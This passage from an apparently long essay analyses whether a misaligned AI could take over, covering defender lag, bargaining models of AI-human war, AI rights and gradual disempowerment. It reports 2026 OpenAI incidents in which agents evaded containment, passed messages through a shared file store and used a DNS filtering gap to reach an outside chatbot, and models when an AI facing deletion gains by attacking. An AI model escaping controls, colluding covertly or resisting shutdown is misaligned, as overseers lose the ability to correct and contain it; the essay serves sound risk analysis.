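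Davidson replied that a takeover would require years of physical construction, so a six-month delay seemed fine. If that is right, just one company making its AI trustworthy would help a great deal, and merging all the companies into one project would be a mistake.

A six-month lead matters more the faster robots and factories multiply. Suppose both sides' industries double at the same steady rate, with the defenders six months behind. The last column uses the contest success function with *m* = 2 and equal skill.

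| Doubling time | Attacker's size relative to defenders | Defenders' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 33% |
| 6 months | 2 | 20% |
| 3 months | 4 | 6% |
| 1 month | 64 | 0.02% |

Davidson has elsewhere estimated that industry would double in about a year soon after AGI. At that rate the lag would be a handicap, though it would be a disaster if industry doubled every month. The table also assumes that the friendly AI starts without anyone else's help. If it had most of the world's existing factories and armies on its side, it could make up for much of the lost time.

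The stronger AI could gain an advantage without waiting for new factories, though. Kokotajlo worried that it might sabotage the weaker AI's defences or think of a strategy the weaker AI had missed. He also distinguished surviving the first strike from winning the war. France might protect its power grid from hackers and still have to defeat an army of robots built in both the United States and China.

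Kokotajlo conceded that reality would probably be messier than the clean strike in *AI 2027*, and agreed that defenders would do better if AI progressed more slowly. Still, he thought people would be in a grim position once the first superintelligence had won the trust of its makers and the government. By then it would command much of *R*, and the defenders would no longer have the larger economy.

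### How the offence-defence balance changes

Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree about whether attack is easier than defence. Scholars of war call this the offence-defence balance, and one measure of it is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defence. AI may change the balance simply by making both sides' efforts much larger.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in some kinds of conflict, more investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, when two small armies face each other along a long border, the attacker can march through a gap in the defender's line. As both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough troops to cover the whole border.

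They made a similar argument about software flaws. In a simple version, a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use only the flaws it finds and the defender misses, which average 100*p*(1 − *p*). The last column below is for an attacker that searches three times as hard, finding each flaw with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws, equal effort | Usable flaws, attacker searches three times as hard |
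|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 24 |
| 50% | 25 | 44 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

This supports Buterin's view of how hacking will eventually turn out. The stronger attacker's large early advantage almost disappears once it has found nearly every flaw and gains nothing from further searching. A defender with the second-best AI can therefore do nearly as well as one with the best.

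But the world has to go through the situations in the middle of the table first. An attacker may also need only one flaw. When the average is one usable flaw, the chance of at least one is about 63%, so the defender has to find around 99.9% of the flaws to get this below 10%. People must then install the corrected software, and they keep writing new programs with new flaws.

Other kinds of attack may not favour the defender in the end. Software has a finite number of flaws at any moment, and fixing one takes little effort. Biological attacks are harder to defend against, because nobody can rewrite the human body as easily as a program and an attacker can keep designing new pathogens.

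### What happened with Covid-19

Scientists identified Covid-19 quickly. Chinese authorities reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on December 31, 2019, and the virus's genetic sequence was public by January 11. Moderna and American government scientists designed a vaccine within two days. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on January 30.

Many people still disagreed about what these facts meant. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, recalls a March 3 article in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One saw rapid growth in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, while the other thought very bad outcomes unlikely because the world usually doesn't change that fast. Cowen leaned towards the first but was not sure which was wiser.

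The project also mentions the panic over Halley's comet in 1910, a reminder that the second camp is often right. It advises acting on the best available estimate without waiting for certainty. That is sound for precautions that cause little disruption, but harder to follow when they involve closing a country's schools and shops.

Delay was harmful because infections multiplied. If cases double every three days, waiting a week means five times as many. Britain ordered a lockdown on March 23, and the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee in June that doing so a week earlier would have at least halved deaths.

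Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on December 31, 2019, and had recorded only seven deaths from COVID-19 by the end of 2020. Other countries could not easily have matched this, because Taiwan is an island and had suffered through the SARS outbreak in 2003. But they had much the same warning, and they fared worse mainly because of how they decided and acted.

Defenders can take months to deploy a countermeasure after designing it. American regulators authorised Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after scientists had designed it, and trials and manufacturing took most of that time. AI might shorten the research further without removing these delays, and an AI that wanted to slow the response could exploit them.

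### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

A company that trains an AI should have the easiest job of any defender, since it owns the machines and can watch everything the model writes, but OpenAI failed in two different ways within three months.

The main failure in July was in detection. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages by writing files to an internal software store, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The store became unstable and stopped working on July 4, and OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day.

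OpenAI did not seem to know that its agents had built a message board and were working together, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. It had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It then widened its monitoring, and in August its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set a rule that staff should pause an activity if nobody clears an alert within 30 minutes.

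On September 20, defenders quickly noticed that a research model had escaped containment, but they were slow to stop it. The model was supposed to answer questions using a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches website names to internet addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the model carried on for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

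The response took about 168 minutes, of which detection took at most 15, so a perfect monitor would have saved less than a tenth of the time. The delay after the acknowledgement was five times as long as the August rule allowed.

OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, according to the company's statement in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet, and monitoring caught it, but detection was of limited use without a working way to stop the model.

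OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. 日本時事新聞 gives the dates as September 20 to October 1. The wider pause seems to have come some days after OpenAI stopped the original run, since *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to September 25.

OpenAI has since shortened the last stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes training without live internet access, as well as a central system for stopping research models. That system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, as OpenAI's *Control Room* explains, or if the system breaks down. Researchers no longer have to build a stopping mechanism into each program.

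Thirty-five seconds is impressive next to two and a half hours, but it covers only the fourth stage and is counted from when a person or an automatic rule decides to act. The system also works only on computers that OpenAI controls, so it couldn't stop a copy of the model already running elsewhere.

Before release, OpenAI's staff use new models outside the isolated research environment. According to 日本時事新聞, these models can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore relies much more on the models' good behaviour and on monitoring. A rogue AI could behave well in training and wait until this stage to act.

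Neither incident was an attempt at takeover. The model in September was trying to answer a question and apparently made little effort to hide, so its detection within 15 minutes is weak evidence of how long a model that hid carefully would go undetected. But even 168 minutes is much shorter than the 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to break into the UK AI Security Institute's test network, so a defender who notices an intrusion near the start has time to interrupt it.

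In June, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site, but OpenAI didn't notify the authorities until September, according to TechSpot. The company found no evidence that the agent had opened individual patients' records. Governments often can't respond to an incident like this until the company responsible reports it.

The pause is good evidence that a leading company will stop valuable work after a warning. But it lasted less than two weeks, and the leading companies are some months apart. A company could lose its position if it paused for six months, so it would have much more reason to resist a pause that long.

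A general slowdown would require rivals to agree. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for one, but their calls helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot. In the same week as the pause, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information about AI dangers. Trump then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. The two governments made some progress on detection and agreement, but the American government ruled out slowing down, the most obvious action.

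### The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks

Defenders had plenty of warning about AI cyberattacks. In June 2026, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Software makers then released security fixes at record rates, and by late September nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

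The rise came soon afterwards. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described the attackers' methods in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The attackers combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software designed for testing an organisation's own security. Martin reports that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities but made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

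This partly answers Yudkowsky, since defenders prepared before the attacks increased. But the attackers relied on familiar weaknesses, so nobody needed to detect a new kind of danger or invent a defence. Organisations only had to install the fixes, and many had not done so.

The NCSC's David Chismon warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He cited the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. An attacker can let an AI try thousands of things and lose little when most fail. But if a hospital's AI defender wrongly shuts down a machine, doctors may lose access to patients' records, so the hospital wants a person to approve each step. The attacker gains time while that person decides.

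These attacks came from people using AI for familiar purposes such as theft, so they provide little evidence about how often AIs go rogue. But they are evidence against assuming that the side with more money will protect itself promptly. Even so, the damage remained a tiny fraction of the world economy, and repeated attacks give organisations a reason to improve their defences. In December, the NCSC was still urging them to respond in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

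### If the AI has already spread

If all these efforts failed, governments might try to attack the AI everywhere at once. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, considered three ways to do this: setting off nuclear weapons high above the earth to produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI programs against the rogue one. He concluded that existing tools might not be effective against an AI that had spread around the world.

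Each option would be difficult even for a united world. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres would also damage power grids and hospitals, and other countries might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks with no common off switch, and the AI could keep running on disconnected machines. A program able to hunt down a powerful AI might itself be hard to control.

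Vermeer's conclusion is discouraging about the last stage, but some copies of an AI could survive without the AI taking control of the world. Copies scattered across ordinary computers would have little computing power. To think on a large scale, the AI would need data centres, which are few, conspicuous and dependent on a steady supply of electricity. Because a few companies own most of the AI chips, they could cut off much of the computing power it needed if they knew which machines it was using and were willing to shut them down.

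That protection will weaken as running AI takes less computing power, since an AI that needs a data centre today might soon be able to make a smaller version of itself that can run without one.

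## Would a powerful AI gain more by fighting than by trading?

An AI able to survive a counterattack would still need a reason to start a war, and Barnett thinks it would often lack one. An AI that wants paperclips could try to seize the world's steel, or it could earn money legally and buy steel. He argues that buying steel may get it more paperclips even if an attack would probably succeed.

His reasons come from the economics of war. Fighting uses up resources that could have produced something else, and whoever starts a war may lose it. He adds that if an AI could easily defeat all of us, then we are no threat to its power, and it gains little by defeating us.

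### When does attacking pay?

Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning, *W* the value to it of winning, *C* the cost of the war, and *T* the value of what it could get by trading. If losing is worth nothing to the AI, it should attack only if

*pW* − *C* > *T*.

Suppose everything on earth is worth 100 units to the AI, and it could get half of this by trading. If it went to war, it would have a 60% chance of taking everything, but it would lose 20 units in the fighting whether or not it won. Attacking is worth 60 − 20 = 40 units on average and trading is worth 50, so it trades.

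A much larger prize can reverse the result. Suppose the winner would also get the rest of the solar system, bringing the total to 1,000,000 units, and the AI could still expect half of that if it traded. The war still destroys only 20 units, because nothing has been built in space yet. Attacking is now worth 599,980 units and trading 500,000. Someone who replied to Barnett made this objection, saying that an AI able to build Dyson spheres (vast arrays of solar collectors around a star) might not care if a war on earth set it back fifty years.

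A larger prize makes the resources lost in fighting unimportant, but it doesn't remove the risk of defeat. An AI with a 40% chance of winning does better by taking half the prize peacefully, however large the prize. The example also assumes that the AI values the millionth unit as much as the first. If value grows with the square root of resources, winning all million units is worth 1,000 and trading for half of them is worth 707. A 60% chance of winning is then worth at most 600, so this AI would trade.

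### Are weak opponents worth attacking?

The same inequality can test Barnett's point about weakness. Suppose the AI keeps its share of the world's resources in peacetime and can fight with that same share. The table uses the contest success function with *m* = 2 and equal skill, and the winner takes 100 units. The last two columns show how much better or worse the AI does by attacking than by trading.

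| AI's share in peacetime | Chance of winning | Attack minus trade, if war costs 10 | Attack minus trade, if war costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | −18.8 | −9.8 |
| 50% | 50% | −10 | −1 |
| 75% | 90% | +5 | +14 |
| 90% | 98.8% | −1.2 | +7.8 |
| 99% | 99.99% | −9 | −0.01 |

Barnett is right that an AI that already owns nearly everything has almost nothing left to win by fighting. The temptation to fight is greatest when the AI would probably win and other people still own a lot. Unfortunately, an AI that grows rich by trading has to pass through this stage on its way to owning 99%.

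The AI may also lose less in a war as its opponents get weaker. If everyone else owned 1% of the world's resources and a war would destroy only 0.5% of them at the AI's expense, the AI would still gain by attacking. Goldstein (2025) applies theories of war to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, but accepts that they don't help us understand people stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing in a conflict when the gap in power is that large. A commenter on the paper's introduction thought that working out how ants might negotiate with humans seemed like a small part of the ants' survival problem.

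Barnett's argument therefore holds only if an AI would lose a lot by fighting people even when they are weak. It might, because other AIs might refuse to deal with an AI that had just robbed its trading partners. But even people who own very little could build a rival AI, which gives the first AI a reason to disarm them.

One critic told Barnett that he was only saying that takeover would be difficult. Barnett replied that he was making a different claim, because an AI might find takeover easy and still prefer a peaceful alternative that was nearly as good.

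Carlsmith points out that the usual case for AI takeover relies heavily on takeover being very easy and almost certain to work. If it is, even the slightest benefit is enough reason for an AI to try. Bostrom imagined an AI with the modest goal of making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world to keep checking that it has really made one. Carlsmith argues that if the attempt might well fail, we have to ask how bad failure would be for the AI, how good its best peaceful option is, and whether it has any aversion to lying or killing. Hanson's doubts about whether an AI could win strengthen Barnett's argument, because anything that lowers *p* makes trade more attractive.

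### Why rational sides still fight

In his 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why states fight even though war is wasteful. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* illustrates his theory with two countries, Strongland and Weakville. Strongland has an 80% chance of winning a war, but the war would destroy 20% of whatever they are fighting over. Strongland can therefore expect 64% of the original total from fighting (80% of the remaining 80%), and Weakville can expect 16%. Any agreement that gives Strongland between 64% and 84% leaves both better off than a war.

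Fearon argues that two sides might fight even when a deal would be better for both, because they disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep an agreement.

#### Private information

Suppose Weakville thinks its own chance of winning is 50%, while Strongland still puts its own at 80%. Weakville now expects 40% from a war and Strongland expects 64%. These add up to 104%, so no agreement can satisfy both. Each could try to correct the other's estimate, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Proving one's strength can also reduce it. An AI that revealed a software flaw it planned to exploit would help its opponents fix the flaw.

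Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AIs. Nobody can work out an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test, nobody has fought a war of this kind, and researchers understand little of how an AI reaches its decisions. Some leaders may also assume that AIs will always obey, and so see nothing to negotiate. Better tests of AI capabilities would help. Two AIs might even agree to simulate their war and accept the result, but each would have to trust the simulation and believe that the loser would keep to the agreement.

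#### Shifting power

Even two sides that agree about everything may fight if one of them is getting stronger. Suppose the world produces 100 units a year and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of this. People have an 80% chance of defeating the AI this year but only a 20% chance next year. If they fight now, they can expect 80% of 80 units in each of the two years, or 128 in all. If they wait, the AI can give them at most all 100 units this year, and next year it need only offer the 16 units they could then expect from a war. Waiting therefore gets them 116 units at most, so they attack now.

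Both sides would gain if the AI could promise people a larger share next year, but nobody could make it keep the promise. An AI that expected people to attack might strike first. Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a future shift in power.

Sudden shifts in power are the most dangerous. In later work, Fearon argued that if power changes gradually, rational opponents may be able to keep adjusting the bargain and avoid war. This supports Barnett to the extent that AI progress is gradual. But some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, and so do people who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein expects compromise on such questions to be unusually difficult.

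#### An AI that expects to be replaced

In that example the AI is the rising side, but an individual AI may be the declining one. Companies replace their models within months, and a misaligned model might expect its successor to have different goals. If so, *T* is small, because the AI has little time left to trade.

Suppose an AI could get 1 unit by cooperating until its owner deletes it. An attack that uses up 2 units and has a 5% chance of winning 100 is worth 5 − 2 = 3 units on average, so the AI should attack. The same AI would not attack if it could count on 50 units in peacetime. Barnett's argument is therefore weakest for AIs that have no future under the current system, which include most misaligned AIs today.

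Such attacks would usually fail, and failures would warn people. But if twenty AIs made independent attempts, each with the same 5% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. An AI would have no reason to take the risk if it expected its successor to pursue the same goals, or if it cared only about finishing its current task.

#### Those with hard power can take what others own

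The person who raised Dyson spheres also asked who would have the weapons in Barnett's system of trade and law. Groups with hard power have often seized other people's property or taxed it heavily, which gives owners a reason to arm themselves. This is also a commitment problem, because nobody can force an armed party to keep its promise to respect property.

The risk of losing property lowers the value of trade. If an AI has a 5% chance each year of losing everything it owns, it can expect about 20 years of income from its property, compared with about 100 years if the chance is 1%. The same calculation applies to people's property in a world where AIs run the armies.

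Seizing property can also deter trade. The historian Pieter Emmer, quoted in Salib and Goldstein (2026), described how the Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portugal, because anyone who had lent money to a Portuguese merchant could lose it if the borrower went to prison. An AI that robbed people might similarly alarm other AIs. But the Inquisition continued for a long time despite the damage to trade, and other AIs might not worry if they were sure that only humans would lose their property.

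Barnett thinks the reasoning behind the fear of expropriation fails when applied to people. Hardly anyone fully shares anybody else's values, yet most people don't try to overthrow their neighbours. But people depend on one another in ways that an AI might not. For example, a person who wants to seize a country needs thousands of others to help, while an AI might be able to use copies of itself.

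### Salib and Goldstein's proposal

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that the law should give AIs more to lose. They begin with a game between humans and AIs under present law:

| | AIs attack | AIs don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans don't attack** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

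Both sides would be better off in peace than in a war. But each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking gets it 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had both chosen differently.

Salib and Goldstein count shutting down or retraining a misaligned AI as an attack on it, because either would stop it from pursuing its goals. By law, an AI is its owner's property, so the owner can shut it down or retrain it at any time, and the police will help if the AI resists. The owner benefits from replacing the AI, but most of the danger from its retaliation falls on everyone else.

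Threats of punishment won't deter an AI that already expects deletion. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would help much by itself. People would give something up and get nothing in return, so an AI would have reason to doubt that they would respect the right for long. A contract in which both sides promise not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

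One proposal would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI might then invent a vaccine in return for computing time, which it could use for its own goals. In the proposal's model, each such trade is worth 3 units to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking at the start.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is wrong if the discount is large enough. Suppose each trade is worth only a fraction *δ* as much as the one before. The total value of trading forever is then

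3 / (1 − *δ*),

which is more than 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade every day, cooperation pays as long as they discount the future by less than about 20% a year. If they trade once a week, the limit is about 3%. The payoffs are only illustrative, so these limits aren't forecasts. But a risk of deletion or confiscation works like a discount, and with too high a risk, no number of trades is enough.

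Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome in their final game. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so trading is its best choice only if it expects the other side to trade. Salib and Goldstein see creating that expectation as part of the law's purpose, since police, judges and companies usually obey the law. This works better if the AI believes the rights will last.

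There is some evidence that trade encourages peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite lower levels of religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. By 1999, about twice as many studies had linked trade with peace as had found the opposite. But trade does not guarantee peace. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

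An AI could also use its earnings to prepare an attack that is more likely to succeed. In the table of peacetime shares above, trade might move an AI from 10%, where attacking is foolish, to 75%, where it is worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely than it seems, because the AI would also have more to gain from further trade. They would still deny AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their activities private. Those limits might slow the shift in power, but they also leave the AI and its owner with something to fight over.

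### Would people have anything left to sell?

Salib and Goldstein admit that their proposal stops working if people have nothing that AIs want. An AI might buy people's land and machines at first, but once it had enough of them, it would have a reason to keep trading only if human labour was still useful to it.

Human labour might stay useful even if AIs became better at every job, because of comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein imagine Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant who would charge $300 to do Alice's tax return. Alice could do it herself in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work, so she hires Betty. Similarly, an AI whose goal was to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its computers, so that it could use all its computing time for the search.

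Whether a powerful AI would gain more by fighting than by trading depends on which resource it is short of. If it is short of chips, people are useful to it because they don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, feeding and housing people uses energy it needs, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. Suppose an AI can do an hour of maintenance with chip time that would otherwise earn it $50. It will pay a person up to $50 for the same work. If chips become so plentiful that that chip time would earn only 50 cents, it will pay at most 50 cents. In a discussion of the proposal, one person similarly objected that companies will be able to produce new AI workers whenever they need them, and that computers will keep using less energy.

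Salib agreed that there are no guarantees but thought that useful trade could last much longer than most people assume. He compared people to South Korea, which became rich partly by trading with the far richer United States. He suggested that even if AIs owned almost everything, people's small share of an enormous economy could make them very wealthy by today's standards.

Barnett expects people to become economically obsolete and live on investments and government benefits, much as retired people do now. Retired people can usually rely on this income because they vote and because workers expect to grow old themselves. An AI will never become an old human, so it would need some other reason to respect people's property.

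### Would an AI build something stronger than itself?

The economist Joshua Gans offers a different reason for restraint in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He imagines a world in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker, and an AI that wants paperclips starts out weaker than every human. If the AI could gain strength using few enough resources, it would keep getting stronger until it could take everything.

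But Gans then assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires one that specialises in power. That AI would soon be stronger than the paperclip maker and would have different goals, so it would keep all the resources for itself. The paperclip maker foresees that it would end up with no paperclips, so it never switches on the power-seeking AI. It may still use research AIs, which can't take anything by force, and it gets its materials through voluntary trade. The difficulty of controlling AI therefore protects people, because the paperclip maker has the same difficulty with the AIs it creates.

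Gans acknowledges that his result depends on both assumptions. If an AI can make itself more powerful while keeping its original goals, or can control its creations better than people control theirs, the danger returns. An AI might also gain strength by copying itself, which would be safe for it as long as the copies didn't each want resources for themselves.

The AI might also accept some risk. Suppose it could get 50 units by trading. If it instead built a more powerful AI, it would get 100 units if the new AI stayed loyal and nothing if the new AI betrayed it. It should build the new AI only if the chance of loyalty is above 50%. If it expected to be deleted and could get only 1 unit by trading, any chance above 1% would be enough.

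AI companies already face the choice Gans describes. Their leaders know they may be unable to control more powerful systems, but they keep building them, partly because they expect competitors to do the same. An AI with competitors would be under similar pressure.

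## Could AIs gain control without defeating the economy at all?

Companies already use AI for some of the economy's work, and if they keep handing over more, AIs may one day run most of it. Hanson's argument, by contrast, is about an AI competing against the world economy. AIs that ran most of the economy could revolt from inside it, or people could lose their influence without any revolt.

### How many copies could run?

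Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs no smarter than people could still defeat everyone in a revolt, because there might be so many of them. Training an AI takes far more computing than running one copy, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will have enough computers to run a huge number of copies.

Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated when AI might match people. He assumed that the AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ operations, and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. Then

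10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years.

The computing used in training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more chips. Karnofsky used a lowish estimate of the computing needed to run each copy. Cotra's central estimate was ten times higher, which would leave about 30 million copies.

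Four years later, training runs are still much smaller than he assumed. The largest one known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times fewer than his figure. But training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, and at that pace they would reach his figure in under five years.

Running a model has turned out to take less computation than he assumed. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, the fragment of text that a language model handles at one time. Nobody knows how many tokens equal a day of human work. An estimate based on how fast people think is about 240,000, while estimates based on GPT-5's performance on METR's software tasks range from 800,000 to 8 million. The table assumes 250 working days a year.

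| | Operations to train | Operations to run one copy for a year | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumptions | 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 317 million |
| Grok 4's training, lowest running cost | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 83 million |
| Grok 4's training, highest running cost | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 420,000 |

These figures are rough because they combine one company's training run with another's running costs, and because chips usually work less efficiently when running a model than when training one.

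Another check is how many agents the world's chips could run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million for leading models, counting the memory shipped through 2027. Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, so at a human pace they would do the work of roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees.

Karnofsky's arithmetic therefore holds up fairly well, but he assumes that the AIs match human workers. Current models do not yet do so, as Epoch AI found when it tried them on its own work. Epoch AI also argued in July that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers.

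### What happens to the two sides?

Karnofsky's calculation changes who belongs to the rest of the world. Suppose AIs run a fraction *a* of the world's resources, and a fraction *m* of those resources is in the hands of AIs that turn against people at the same time. If we ignore whatever the first rebel owned, the resource ratio is

(1 − *am*) / *am*.

With *m* at one half, the ratio is 199 when AIs run 1% of the world's resources, 9 when they run 20%, and about 1.2 when they run 90%. The AIs don't have to outgrow anyone in this formula, because people hand them the resources in order to make money.

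Hanson can reply that *m* will be small because the AIs will have different owners and goals. But Karnofsky thought AIs built in similar ways might well share goals. Many AIs could also rebel at about the same time without any agreement, as in Carlsmith's types of correlation.

Running something is also different from controlling it. A bank's AI may approve every loan while the bank's staff can still switch it off. Karnofsky accepted that people could attack the sites with most of the servers once a revolt was obvious, so he thought the AIs would first need a base that people couldn't easily shut down. They might get human allies to rent property for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing ordinary work. In setting up that base, they would face most of the same obstacles as any other rogue AI, though they would start with far more resources.

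### Losing influence without a revolt

In 2019, Christiano described how people might lose control more quietly, and Hanson quotes his account at length in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Christiano expected AI to be much better at goals people can measure quickly than at goals they can't measure. For example, an AI can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants.

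In Christiano's account, companies keep reporting profits but increasingly earn them by manipulating customers and regulators. The police reduce the number of complaints and give people a false sense of security. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. Systems that seek influence do well in such a world, and eventually so many of them may fail together that people can't recover.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) develops this into an argument about institutions. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without people. A government needs workers to tax and soldiers who will carry out its orders, and it has trouble ruling a public that refuses to cooperate, so people have power over it beyond what its constitution gives them.

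If AIs do most of the work, most tax revenue will come from the companies that own them. If AIs also do the policing, the government will lose little by ignoring what people want. This can happen without any AI disobeying anyone. Each company replaces its staff because its competitors are doing so, and each government automates its army because its enemies are. The changes reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can spend money lobbying for laws that suit them.

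Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people get richer but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they eventually can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

The closest existing case is the rentier state, a government funded by oil or other natural wealth that hardly needs to tax its citizens. Several Gulf monarchies pay their citizens generous benefits while giving them little say in politics. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil, but it was already one before it found any. Its government also still needed Norwegians to staff the army, the schools and nearly everything else, whereas a government with enough capable AI would not need its citizens for that work.

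Sceptics question both how likely and how bad this is. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts the danger at about a tenth of that from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. It also argues that handing decisions to an aligned AI could be a great improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and suggests that we could deal with the problems as they emerge. We probably could if they emerged while governments still depended on us, but the power to demand a correction is one of the things people would be losing.

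Another criticism, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their place in society. If mass unemployment led to riots, or left companies with too few customers, investment in AI might collapse before the process was complete.

### Hanson's answer

Hanson's answer to Christiano also applies to much of what Kulveit and colleagues wrote later. An AI that works for you is an agent in the economist's sense, meaning someone you pay to act for you. Agents can get more from you than you would need to pay them if you could see everything they know and do. Economists call the extra an agency rent.

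In 2023, Hanson allowed that AIs might take two or four times as much as today's leaders. He used these rents as a rough measure of how badly people control their organisations. Managers take more at charities and publicly traded companies than at privately held firms. People who are culturally distant from their leaders, such as the poor, tend to lose more, and people would be culturally very distant from AIs. Hanson relied on competition to keep the higher rents tolerable, as it does today.

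Suppose managers now take 5% of the income from people's property and AIs would take 20%. Owners would keep 80% instead of 95%. But if the total income from their property grew tenfold, owners would still receive more than eight times as much as they do now.

The result looks different if the AIs save what they take. Hanson acknowledged in his reply to Christiano that AIs might accumulate capital and eventually control most of it, but he treated this as a separate and well-known concern. Suppose capital earns a return of *r* a year and the AIs take a fraction *c* of what people's capital earns. People spend a quarter of the rest and reinvest the remainder, so their capital grows at the rate *g* = 0.75(1 − *c*)*r*. The AIs start with nothing and reinvest everything. After *t* years, the AIs' capital divided by people's is

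[*cr* / (*r* − *g*)] × (*e*^((*r* − *g*)*t*) − 1).

The table shows when the AIs would own half of all capital if *r* were 30%, which would require an enormous acceleration of growth.

| Rent taken by AIs | Years until AIs own half | People's capital by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22 | 114 times |
| 10% | 15 | 20 times |
| 20% | 9 | 5 times |

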